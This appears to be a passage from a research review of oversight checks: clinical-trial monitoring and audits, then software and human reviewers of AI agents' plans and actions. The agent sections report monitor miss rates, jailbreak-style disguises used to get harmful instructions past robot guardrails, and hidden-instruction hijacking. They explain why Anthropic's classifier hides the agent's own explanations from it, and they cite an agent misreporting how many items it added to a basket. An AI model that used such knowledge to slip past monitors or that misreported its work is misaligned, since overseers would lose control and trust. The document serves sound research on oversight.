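The French OPTIMON study was less reassuring. Klatte's doctoral thesis gives its results for 759 participants at 68 sites. Major faults remained for 40% of participants under monitoring adapted to risk and 34% under full monitoring. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 11%. They estimated a difference of 8%, but the data were compatible with one of up to 22%, so they could not show that the lighter scheme was good enough. Much of the gap came from faults in eligibility (12% against 6%). An ineligible participant may be someone the drug is especially likely to harm, as the FDA said of Jesse Gelsinger. Full monitoring cost up to 3.4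 times as much as the lighter scheme.

The largest of these experiments was part of START, an international trial of HIV treatment. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 196 sites to yearly monitoring visits or to none. All the sites had central checks, and their own staff inspected their records twice a year. A higher number here means that monitoring found more faults, because the team counted faults found, whereas ADAMON's auditors counted faults that remained.

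Problems were found for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits identified 12 people who should not have been in the trial, compared with one identified at the unvisited sites, and more late reports of serious medical events. They found no fraud. The visits cost over $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional participant with a recorded problem. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged that they were of limited value to the trial.

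Sponsors might use their monitoring budgets better if central checks could identify which sites to visit. Stenning and colleagues tested this by visiting 42 sites that central checks had flagged and 42 similar unflagged sites. They found new major or critical faults at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others. Most of the faults concerned consent, and many arose because staff had not asked participants to sign again after a minor change to the information sheet. When those re-signing faults were excluded, the figures were 86% and 60%. The flags were somewhat informative, but a sponsor who skipped the unflagged sites would have missed many faults. Flagging worked better in a smaller study that Klatte describes, which found serious faults at 11 of 12 flagged sites and two of nine others.

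Checking less can also shift work to other staff. In another study in Klatte's thesis, monitors who verified only the most important figures saved 177 hours. Data managers and site staff then spent an estimated 294 extra hours sorting out queries about the rest, and the total cost rose by about €3,000.

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, summarises a 2021 review of eight such studies, including ADAMON, OPTIMON and START. In ADAMON and OPTIMON combined, the risk of remaining major faults was 1.03 times as high under lighter monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.33. The reviewers have moderate certainty that lighter monitoring is no worse, but low or very low certainty about most of the other comparisons.

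The review does not show whether participants came to less harm, because its outcomes were faults, recruitment, follow-up and cost, not injuries or deaths. Faults are a poor substitute for measures of harm. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that 214 monitoring visits at a Swiss university hospital produced 2,961 findings. Of these, 46% were administrative, 49% concerned patients' rights, and under 5% concerned anything else, including safety.

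*Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials, notes that both US and European regulators were encouraging sponsors to adapt monitoring to risk in 2013, four years before ADAMON's results appeared. The regulators seem to have been right about the cost. The trials measured something other than safety, so they can't settle whether the regulators were right about that too.

### What audits find, and who hears about it

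An audit can show how far a study departed from its approved plan. In ADAMON, 25% of patients had at least one major fault in how staff gave the treatment, but the share ranged from about 2% in one trial to 87% in another. With differences that large, any general rate of departure from plans is misleading. A protocol with dozens of rules gives staff more chances to break one, so a high rate may reflect the plan as much as the staff.

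Researchers also depart from the plan when they report results. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the published articles on 102 trials with the protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, a main result the trial was designed to measure. On average, they had incompletely reported 65% of a trial's harm outcomes. When Chan and colleagues asked about unreported outcomes, 86% of the researchers who replied denied that there were any, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

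The approved protocols made it possible to detect the selective reporting. The ethics committees had held these protocols for years, but it wasn't their job to compare them with the articles. Selective reporting can injure later patients, whose doctors read that a drug is safer than it is, but not the people in the trial, who have usually finished it by then.

Inspectors sometimes find much more serious problems. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, used FDA documents to identify 57 published trials in which inspectors had found significant violations at one or more sites. The documents described false information in 22 of the trials, failures to follow the protocol in 42, and problems with reporting adverse events in 14. Only three of 78 articles based on these trials mentioned the violations. Seife selected the trials for their violations,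 so they don't show how common fraud is.

A regulator can use an unpublished audit to discount bad data or disqualify a researcher. But doctors who read the published study, and ethics boards that consult it when judging the next one, will trust results that the FDA has reason to doubt. Keeping such problems out of the public record can endanger later volunteers. Two volunteers fell ill in San Francisco in 1978, and their illnesses were still unreported when Ellen Roche inhaled the same drug.

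Most audits also come too late to protect the participants. ADAMON's auditors audited five of the 11 trials after the last patient's final visit, four more after enrolment had closed, and only two during enrolment.

Audits of the ethics boards themselves are rare. According to GAO, about 1,800 organisations run roughly 2,300 boards in the US. The FDA conducts an average of 133 inspections a year, and the HHS office aims for three or four routine ones. At that rate, visiting every organisation once would take about 13 years.

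### The end of yearly review for most low-risk studies

Until January 2019, the Common Rule required US ethics boards to re-examine every ongoing study it covered at least once a year. Revised rules then dropped that requirement for most studies that pose minimal risk, and for riskier studies once the researchers are only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board may still insist on yearly review if it records its reasons. The FDA's separate rules for drug and device trials did not change at the same time.

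No published study appears to show whether participants were better or worse off afterward. Such a study would need a very large sample, because minimal-risk research by definition exposes people to little more danger than daily life does.

The change is probably sensible anyway. A yearly report from one hospital would not have exposed the danger in CAST, because the local board would have seen a few deaths without knowing which patients were taking the drugs. A board has even less to find in a study of only questionnaires or leftover blood samples. It could use the time to review protocols with real risks, where Lidz and colleagues saw many gaps go unmentioned.

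Without a yearly review, though, a board that asked for a change in a low-risk study may never learn whether the researchers made it. Coleman and Bouësseau argue that one basic test of an ethics board is whether researchers follow its guidance, and the yearly review was an obvious time to ask.

### Which check catches which harm

No published study seems to have tested an ethics board, monitors and auditors on the same harms and counted what each one caught. The existing studies counted different things, so the table below can't rank the three checks. It shows what each has caught at least once and where it has failed.

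| Check | What it has caught | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board, before the study | Poor consent forms; a fictitious device with no safety evidence, at two of three boards | The same device at the third board; infusions too close together in London |
| Data monitoring committee | Excess deaths on three heart drugs | Cannot act until enough people have come to harm |
| Site visits | Ineligible participants; unreported adverse events; missing consent forms | No sign in ADAMON that visits prevented violations |
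| Central checks | Some of the sites with serious faults | Serious faults at most unflagged sites in the cancer trials |
| Audits and inspections | Broken protocols; false data; missing outcomes | Usually too late for participants, and often absent from the published article |

The closest to a direct comparison comes from ADAMON, where monitors and auditors both examined consent for 1,402 patients. Monitors reported problems for 432 of them, and for 298 of those the auditors found nothing left to report, because someone had followed up. The auditors also found problems for 76 patients whom the monitors had passed. Monitors missed at least 15% of the patients with a known consent problem, and the true miss rate may be higher, since auditors miss things too. Because these figures come from checking documents that reviewers had in front of them, they provide little evidence of how often a monitor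 would notice that a patient was in danger.

The London trial and CAST suggest that advance review and monitoring can catch almost entirely different harms. In London, an objection to the infusion times could have spared five men whom no monitor could have helped. In CAST, only a count of deaths by treatment revealed the danger. Both trials support combining the two checks, but two famous trials can't show how often the checks catch different harms. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the board objected to, what the monitors found and who was hurt in many ordinary studies.

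## Experiments with software that reviews agents' plans

People who test software reviewers know which plans are dangerous because they wrote or labelled those plans themselves, whereas people who study ethics boards seldom know which protocols were dangerous. The testers can therefore measure miss rates and false alarm rates directly, though it is less clear how far those rates hold outside the test.

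### How the software reaches a verdict

The simplest reviewers apply fixed rules. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that can operate a computer, with a filter that checks each plan before anything runs. A plan may use only eleven named tools and have at most eight steps. The filter also rejects the whole plan if either the plan or the user's request contains any of about thirty forbidden patterns, such as the command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The user then hears a one-line refusal.

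Rules like these are fast and predictable, but they match words without assessing what an action would do. Because "password" is a forbidden pattern, the filter would refuse a reminder to change a password. A pattern for deleting local folders would not match the command that removed three branches from a shared server.

Most of the recently tested reviewers are language models. A plan reviewer receives the user's request and the plan, often with a description of the tools or a picture of the room, and returns a verdict. A reviewer of single actions reads the proposed action and usually some of the agent's earlier steps. The reviewer in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, the full details of the action, a description of the tool and up to 20 earlier steps. If it crashes, times out or gives an invalid answer, the action does not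 go ahead.

Designs differ most in what happens after a refusal. In that system, a single block ends the run. Anthropic's action classifier sends the refusal back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, not a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task, as it would in the stricter design.

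### Napkins beside a lit burner

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that plans to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step looks harmless while the burner is off, so a reviewer that checks each step only against the kitchen's current state will approve both, and the napkins may catch fire.

Only a check of the whole plan can catch this before the robot does anything. A check on each action could still catch it in time, at the second step, if the reviewer looked at the kitchen again and saw the flame. But the second step would be too late if an agent planned to delete a backup and then make a risky change to the database, because the backup would already be gone.

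Chen and colleagues tested reviewers on 1,992 robot plans, half of them dangerous. Each plan came with an instruction and a picture of the scene. Three AI models had labelled the plans, and human experts removed any whose label was wrong or doubtful. The paper reports accuracy and F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. Because half the plans are dangerous, the rates of both errors can be estimated from accuracy and F1.

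| Reviewer | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, larger version | 87% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 32% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 14% | 27% |
| EMBGuard, judging one step at a time | 61% | 13% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 81% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.5 let through about a third of the dangerous plans, while Claude blocked more than a quarter of the safe ones. Accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between them, because the better choice depends on how harmful a fire is compared with a delay.

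Llama Guard 4 filters harmful text and images, and a plan to put napkins beside a stove contains neither. EMBGuard looks for physical danger, but it checks each step separately, and Chen and colleagues counted a plan as dangerous if EMBGuard flagged any step. Under that rule, a reviewer that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless steps, independently of one another, would flag 57% of harmless eight-step plans.

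PlanGuard is a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on 13,692 plans labelled by the same three-model method. This training gave it an advantage over the general models, but it lost some of that advantage on types of hazard left out of the training. Its false alarm rate on those hazards was about 18%, compared with 9% on plans like those it was trained on. Its miss rate stayed at about 12%.

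A smaller test has 50 tasks, each with one safe and one dangerous plan for the same instruction and picture. Every step of the dangerous plan looks safe on its own. PlanGuard caught 44 of the 50 dangerous plans and wrongly flagged 27 of the 50 safe ones when it read whole plans. It caught 30 and wrongly flagged 24 when it judged one step at a time.

Many of the 30 catches were probably false alarms that happened to involve dangerous plans, because the individual steps contained nothing to find and the detector flagged safe plans nearly as often. Reading the whole plan clearly helped, but a reviewer that blocks more than half of all safe plans is not useful for deciding which plans may run.

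The step-by-step version also saw only the first picture, taken before the robot had moved. The test therefore shows the value of considering the steps together, but not that a reviewer must do so before the first action. A reviewer that checked each action with a current picture and a memory of earlier steps might have done as well.

Memory also matters when reviewing software agents. *SafetyDrift* (2026) points out that reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe on their own, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may leak them. A plan reviewer can see that the email follows the reading, but it cannot see the credentials if the agent has not yet opened the document. An action reviewer that had seen the document's contents would have better evidence, provided it still had them when the agent was about to send the email.

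### Risks inserted into harmless plans

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest test of plan review for agents that operate software rather than robots, with 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. An AI model made each risky plan from a harmless one by changing a step, replacing several steps, diverting the plan to a harmful ending, or adding a harmful detour that still led to the original last step. A pair of plans stayed in the test only if all three human reviewers approved it.

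Huang and colleagues trained a reviewer called Safiron, which judges whether a plan is risky, names the type of risk and briefly explains why. It flagged 97% of the risky plans and was 95% accurate overall, so it must have wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, flagged 99% of the risky plans, but its overall accuracy was only 42.5%, compared with 60% for approving every plan. It must therefore have flagged about 95% of the harmless plans as well.

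Much of Safiron's lead may come from training on examples similar to those in the test. Its training set of about 20,000 examples contained risks inserted in the same four ways. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026, *StepGuard*) later ran Safiron on five other safety tests, where its accuracy ranged from 53% to 77%. Those tests are a little unfair to Safiron because they consist of finished runs and single actions, while it was trained to judge plans. But a company that installed it would also be giving it material unlike its training examples.

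Zheng and colleagues found that other reviewers tend to either reject many safe examples or pass many unsafe ones. One model trained to guard agents caught 99% of unsafe examples but passed only 27% of safe ones. A small general model passed 99% of the safe examples but caught only 22% of the unsafe ones. Either model could look excellent to a buyer who saw only one of its two error rates.

### Before planning, on the plan or before each action

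An operator also has to decide where to put a reviewer. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three positions using a simulated household robot. They gave it 300 harmless instructions and 300 harmful ones, and disguised the harmful ones in five ways to get past the robot's own refusals. When GPT-4o planned the robot's actions with no other check, an average of 48% of the harmful instructions led to harm in the simulator.

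In the study, the classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision read either the instruction alone, before the robot had made a plan, or the finished plan. Two other systems, AgentSpec and RoboSafe, checked each action just before the robot carried it out. All results below are for versions that read only text.

| Check | Position | Harmful instructions blocked | Harmless instructions blocked | Harmful instructions that led to harm |
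|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Before planning | 60% | 3% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | On the plan | 56% | 22% | 21% |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 20% | 3% | 36% |
| RoboSafe | Before each action | 93% | 91% | 6% |

Having Llama Guard check the plan instead of the instruction prevented no additional harm and blocked about eight times as many harmless tasks. EMBGuard followed the same pattern, with harm at about 20% whether it checked the instruction or the plan. When Wang and colleagues repeated the study with another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, EMBGuard's false alarm rate rose from 18% on the instruction to 27% on the plan. They suggest that a list of concrete actions contains verbs that look risky out of context. For example, picking up a knife is a normal part of making a salad.

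These averages make plan review look worse than it is because they leave out how much the check before planning varied. Llama Guard failed to step in on 15% to 67% of harmful instructions when it read the instruction, depending on the disguise, and on 41% to 48% when it read the plan. The plan still has to list what the robot will do, however the instruction is disguised.

An attacker would choose the disguise that works best, so the worst case matters more than the average. With Llama Guard, the most effective disguise led to harm 33% of the time when the software checked the instruction before planning and 24% when it checked the plan. With EMBGuard, the figures were 35% and 23%. Reviewing the plan is therefore better against a determined attacker, but checking the instruction would cause far less disruption in a household where nobody disguises anything.

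RoboSafe did by far the most to prevent harm, and AgentSpec was the weakest system tested. Wang and colleagues attribute RoboSafe's result to when it reviews the agent's work, since it checks each action against the current state of the simulated home. But AgentSpec works at the same point, so timing can't be the main reason. The two systems also decide differently. AgentSpec applies fixed rules, which took almost no time, while RoboSafe has a language model reason about every action, which took about 23 seconds per task.

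RoboSafe was also little better than random blocking at separating harmful instructions from harmless ones. It blocked 93% of harmful instructions and 91% of harmless ones. With the second planner, the figures were 77% and 75%. A robot guarded by RoboSafe finished 11% of its harmless tasks, compared with 65% for a robot with no guard.

These results therefore seem to depend more on how a system decides, and how readily it objects, than on when it checks. The comparison is imperfect because nobody tested the same classifier in all three positions, and because RoboSafe, unlike AgentSpec, can also propose a corrected action. But action-level checks can be less disruptive. Zheng and colleagues' own reviewer, StepGuard, checks each action of a software agent. In two sets of tests that used hidden instructions to try to hijack the agent, StepGuard cut the rate of successful attacks by 77%, and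 the share of useful tasks the agent completed fell by only 2.8 percentage points. In a third set, which included openly harmful requests, completion of the harmless tasks fell from 71% to 53%.

Pictures did not help the robot's guards. When Llama Guard was also given the robot's camera view, it became more lenient but no more accurate. The share of harmful instructions it failed to block at the planning stage rose from 44% to 66%, while false alarms fell from 22% to 12%. PlanGuard relies on pictures and did much better in its own test, perhaps because it was trained to pick out what matters in them.

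One system in the study, RoboGuard, responds to a dangerous plan by asking the planner for another. Wang and colleagues recorded it as failing to intervene on 82% of harmful instructions, yet only 24% ended in harm, half the rate without a guard. They attribute the reduction to replanning. If they are right, a reviewer can prevent harm without ending the task by having the planner produce a better plan. Tasks took nearly three times as long with RoboGuard as without it.

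### Why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations

In March 2026, Anthropic published a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate for its action classifier, based on real work by its own staff. The sample included only 52 overstepping actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, answers yes or no, and leans toward blocking. On its own, it would miss 6.6% of overstepping actions and wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary ones. Any action it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons at length before deciding. The second stage cuts the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to about 0.4%, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. In August 2026, the company made the classifier the default for most subscribers,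 after it matched or outperformed human approvers on every measure tested.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion or that a branch was its own. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's actions, because a web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker.

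In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions to the classifier's input made it worse at catching actions that overstepped. With only the agent's actions as input, and not the user's messages, the classifier had the lowest miss rate but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose uses the user's messages and the agent's actions. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, this version cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

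A plan reviewer cannot have the same protection, because the agent wrote the plan. "Delete the merged branches" describes an action and asserts that the branches have been merged. An operator could strip out the agent's reasons and require exact commands, which would bring plan review closer to Anthropic's design. But the agent often doesn't know those commands until it has done some of the work. The reviewer must then either trust a description or send the agent back to find out more.

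### How early software can recognise a danger

Plan review comes before the first action, when the evidence of danger may not exist yet. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how early a monitor can recognise danger in 1,139 simulated runs that all lead to harm if nobody intervenes. It marks two points in each run, the first visible sign of danger and the step that would make the harm irreversible. In one example, the first sign is a message that certain files are critical, and the irreversible step is the agent's command to delete them all without confirmation.

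Sixteen language models read the runs one turn at a time and could stop them at any turn. The best, GPT-4o, stopped 41% of the runs after the first sign of danger but before it was too late, and named the right type of danger. The average across the models was 28%. Hardly any stops came too late, but nearly half came before the first sign of danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped 64% of the runs before that sign.

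Those early stops would have prevented the harm, but they were guesses. Sun and colleagues found that many models react to alarming words. When they replaced words such as "knife", "steam" and "transfer" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's premature stops shifted into the right period. For each open-weight model they retested, at most 27 did. A reviewer that rejects a plan because it mentions a bank transfer is also guessing, since in runs like these the plan still appears harmless.

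A trained monitor can do much better, at least on runs similar to those it was trained on. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one to estimate how risk builds up over a run. On new runs from the collection used for training, it stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4% of safe runs. Those rates would fit 26 of 27 unsafe runs and one of 27 safe runs, so the sample may have been very small. On another collection, which covered data leaks and stolen credentials, the monitor stepped in before the hazardous action in only 35% of unsafe runs.

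That second result is less bad than it sounds, because DreamGuard raised an alarm at some point in 77% of those runs, and a check can still act in time if it stops the hazardous action itself. Early warning is most useful when the hazardous action is hard to recognise on its own, or when the steps before it have already done damage. In other cases, an operator could accept a later warning in exchange for better evidence.

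### What invented hazards leave out

Dangerous plans are far more common in the tests than in ordinary work. Half of Chen and colleagues' plans are dangerous. If only 1% were, as in the invented example of 10,000 plans, about 6% of PlanGuard's objections would be correct, given its error rates. For Safiron, the figure would be about 13%, even on plans like those it was trained on.

The tests also leave out the hardest cases by design. Chen and colleagues removed plans whose label remained in doubt, and Huang and colleagues kept only plans that three people approved unanimously. This is a sensible way to build an answer key, but three careful people might disagree about whether "clean up old branches" covers the branches on a shared server. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined similarly depended on how far the user's consent went.

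In Anthropic's tests, the same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, but 17% of the 52 real actions. The two sets involve different kinds of danger, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reviewer may do worse on real mistakes than on invented ones. The real set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed.

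An inserted hazard may also be easier to spot than one that arises naturally. When an AI model adds a harmful step to a finished plan, the step may fit badly with the rest. A capable agent that misunderstands its task would write a consistent plan with the same mistake throughout. Simulations, such as those set in a kitchen, also include only the dangers that their designers thought of. A real plan may be dangerous because of a fact they didn't anticipate, such as a colleague on leave still needing the `payments-test` branch.

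Most of these experiments scored the reviewer's verdicts without carrying out the plans. Wang and colleagues ran the robot's actions and counted the harm, but only in a simulator and only for deliberately harmful instructions. None of the tests measured how much harm plan review would prevent when well-meaning users give agents legitimate tasks, which is how most people use them. To measure that, an operator could randomly assign real tasks to run with or without a plan reviewer, keep the other checks in place for both groups, and compare the harm.

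## Experiments with people who review agents' plans

A user who reviews an agent's plan may know things that no software reviewer does, but may also skim the plan or assume it is sound because its steps are neatly listed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test how well people review these plans.

### Six errands with an AI assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant and six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved.

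Participants were in four groups of about 60. One group could edit the assistant's plan before it started. Another could approve, comment on or replace each action while the assistant worked. A third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone earned a five-pence bonus for each sound plan and each correct result.

The plans for the first three errands had faults:

- The currency plan put two trades, buying euros and selling dollars, into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it made the first trade and skipped the second.
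- The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number.
- The repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the assistant's tools, and the assistant responded by requesting the same repair twice.

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, 80% and 89% trusted the currency plan, 89% and 79% trusted the credit card plan, and 97% and 90% trusted the repair plan. People who could edit were no better at judging their final plans.

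Some of this trust was reasonable, because the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time when it worked alone from the faulty credit card plan. The currency plan is a clearer test because it never worked unless somebody changed it, yet at least four in five people trusted it. But its steps also made sense as English. To spot the fault, participants had to remember from the tutorial that each step could produce only one action, which is different from recognising that a step is dangerous.

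The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

| Errand | Original plan | Neither | Editing only | Stepping in only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Japan trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
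| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly. Editing clearly improved the results for the currency errand and clearly worsened them for the alarms.

He et al. also scored every plan from 1 to 5. Editing raised the currency plan's average score from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. It lowered the scores of the repair plan and all three correct plans. The correct plans started at 5 and ended with averages between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Some deletions were right, since the repair plan had an unnecessary step, but others may have removed details the assistant needed. Editing probably did slightly more damage than these scores show, because the analysis left out four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

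The four-factor product for the share of harm stopped doesn't count the damage done when review makes a good plan worse. This omission matters when nearly all plans are harmless. In the invented example of 10,000 plans, the reviewer objects to 495 harmless ones. If one in 20 of those objections led to a change that introduced a new harm, review would cause about 25 harms while preventing 24. Most of the spoiled plans in the experiment would have led to nothing worse than a missed alarm, but a reviewer who rewrites steps without knowing how the agent uses them could do more damage elsewhere.

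### A correct plan and the wrong itinerary

In the Japan task, the user wanted a week-long trip with seven attractions, including the deer park in Nara on 4 October, and hotels for no more than 10,000 yen a night. The assistant planned to draw up itineraries, ask the user to choose one and book hotels to match, and this plan needed no correction.

At the second step, the assistant often made the choice itself and picked the first route, although the second route matched the request. It then booked hotels for the wrong route.

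Editing the plan could not prevent this, because the itineraries did not exist when people read the plan. Only 3% of people who could edit but not step in got the right result, compared with 6% of those who could do neither. People who could step in saw the assistant's choice before it took effect and could compare it with the request, which raised the success rate, but only to 22% or 23%. This was the only errand in which stepping in produced significantly more correct results.

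*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, makes the same general point, that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of an action. Such errors were common in the experiment. The assistant had a plan with the top score in 717 cases, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them (33%). In about half of those failures, the assistant chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action, which is annoying but seldom dangerous. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

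The currency errand had the opposite result. People who could only step in never succeeded, because they could change the actions the assistant proposed but could not add the missing second trade. This was partly due to the software, since the user of an ordinary agent could ask for that trade.

He and colleagues measured task errors in a simulation, not harm. They scored a wrong alarm and a mishandled $12,000 payment alike. Participants had no button for refusing a plan, so the study is better evidence about editing than about approval. People who could edit the plans reported less confidence in them and more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

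### Planning together with an agent

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, some of which relied on a plan. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help people stop visible problematic actions to the same degree. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

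Editing plans did little good overall in the errands experiment, which may seem inconsistent with this result. Both results could be right if agreeing on a plan limits what an agent then does, even when the reviewer overlooks particular faults. In that case, counting the faults a reviewer spots would understate the value of planning. However, a problematic action is not the same as a harm, and 48 people is a small number for comparing four strategies.

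In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people built spreadsheets with an AI agent, both with and without a plan mode. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the plan, and could run it as far as a chosen step and check the result before continuing. Participants preferred plan mode and made fewer refinements afterward, but the finished workbooks were not notably different.

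The study had little chance of showing that plan review prevents harm, because its tasks were open-ended and contained no planted dangers. The instructions also kept low-level details out of the plan, so a reader could not have found an error such as a formula that refers to the wrong column. The most relevant feature for safety may be the option to stop partway, which gives a person a set time to look at real results. In early trials, Kumar and colleagues found that a single agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They solved this by assigning planning to a separate agent with no editing tools.

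Plan review does not guarantee a good result, even when combined with other checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web agent that lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical trouble, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

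Together, 16 of the 31 attempts produced wrong results. In the pizza case, the agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed this mistake, because it occurred afterward. The tasks were chosen to cause errors some of the time, and there was no group without plan review, so the failure rate cannot show whether the checks helped.

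### One dangerous command among the prompts

The largest experiment tested action approval instead of plan review. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them it was running a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

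Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110.

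Testers caught 14% of the commands overall but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people. This is another case of the positive covariance that Littlewood and colleagues described.

Testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but unless Anthropic chose the position of the dangerous command at random, part of the decline could also reflect differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

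The testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look like ordinary work. The overall effect of these differences is unclear. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their refusals do not show how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

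The 13.6% figure is not the share of dangerous plans that people catch. People see far fewer plans than permission prompts, so their catch rate should decline less within a session, but even testers early in a session missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If plan reviewers did no better, the reviewer in the invented example would stop about eight of the 100 harms instead of 24. Claude Code users reject plans more often than single commands, but nobody has planted a dangerous step in those plans to see how many users would catch it.

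Unlike the other studies, Anthropic's also compared harm in real sessions. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

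This favours the classifier over manual approval, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. The classifier was still optional, and people who chose it may have had different habits or safer tasks. Anthropic was also arguing for turning its own product on by default. The comparison concerned the approval of actions, so it does not show whether reading a plan first would have prevented any of those harms.

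### Questions and displays that might help reviewers

Making people think harder before they approve a plan might help them notice its faults. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI system's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts it had produced from them. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

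One group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed in writing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". If an agent is about to delete old branches, for example, a reviewer who is asked about assumptions might notice that the agent treats "old" as meaning "no longer needed".

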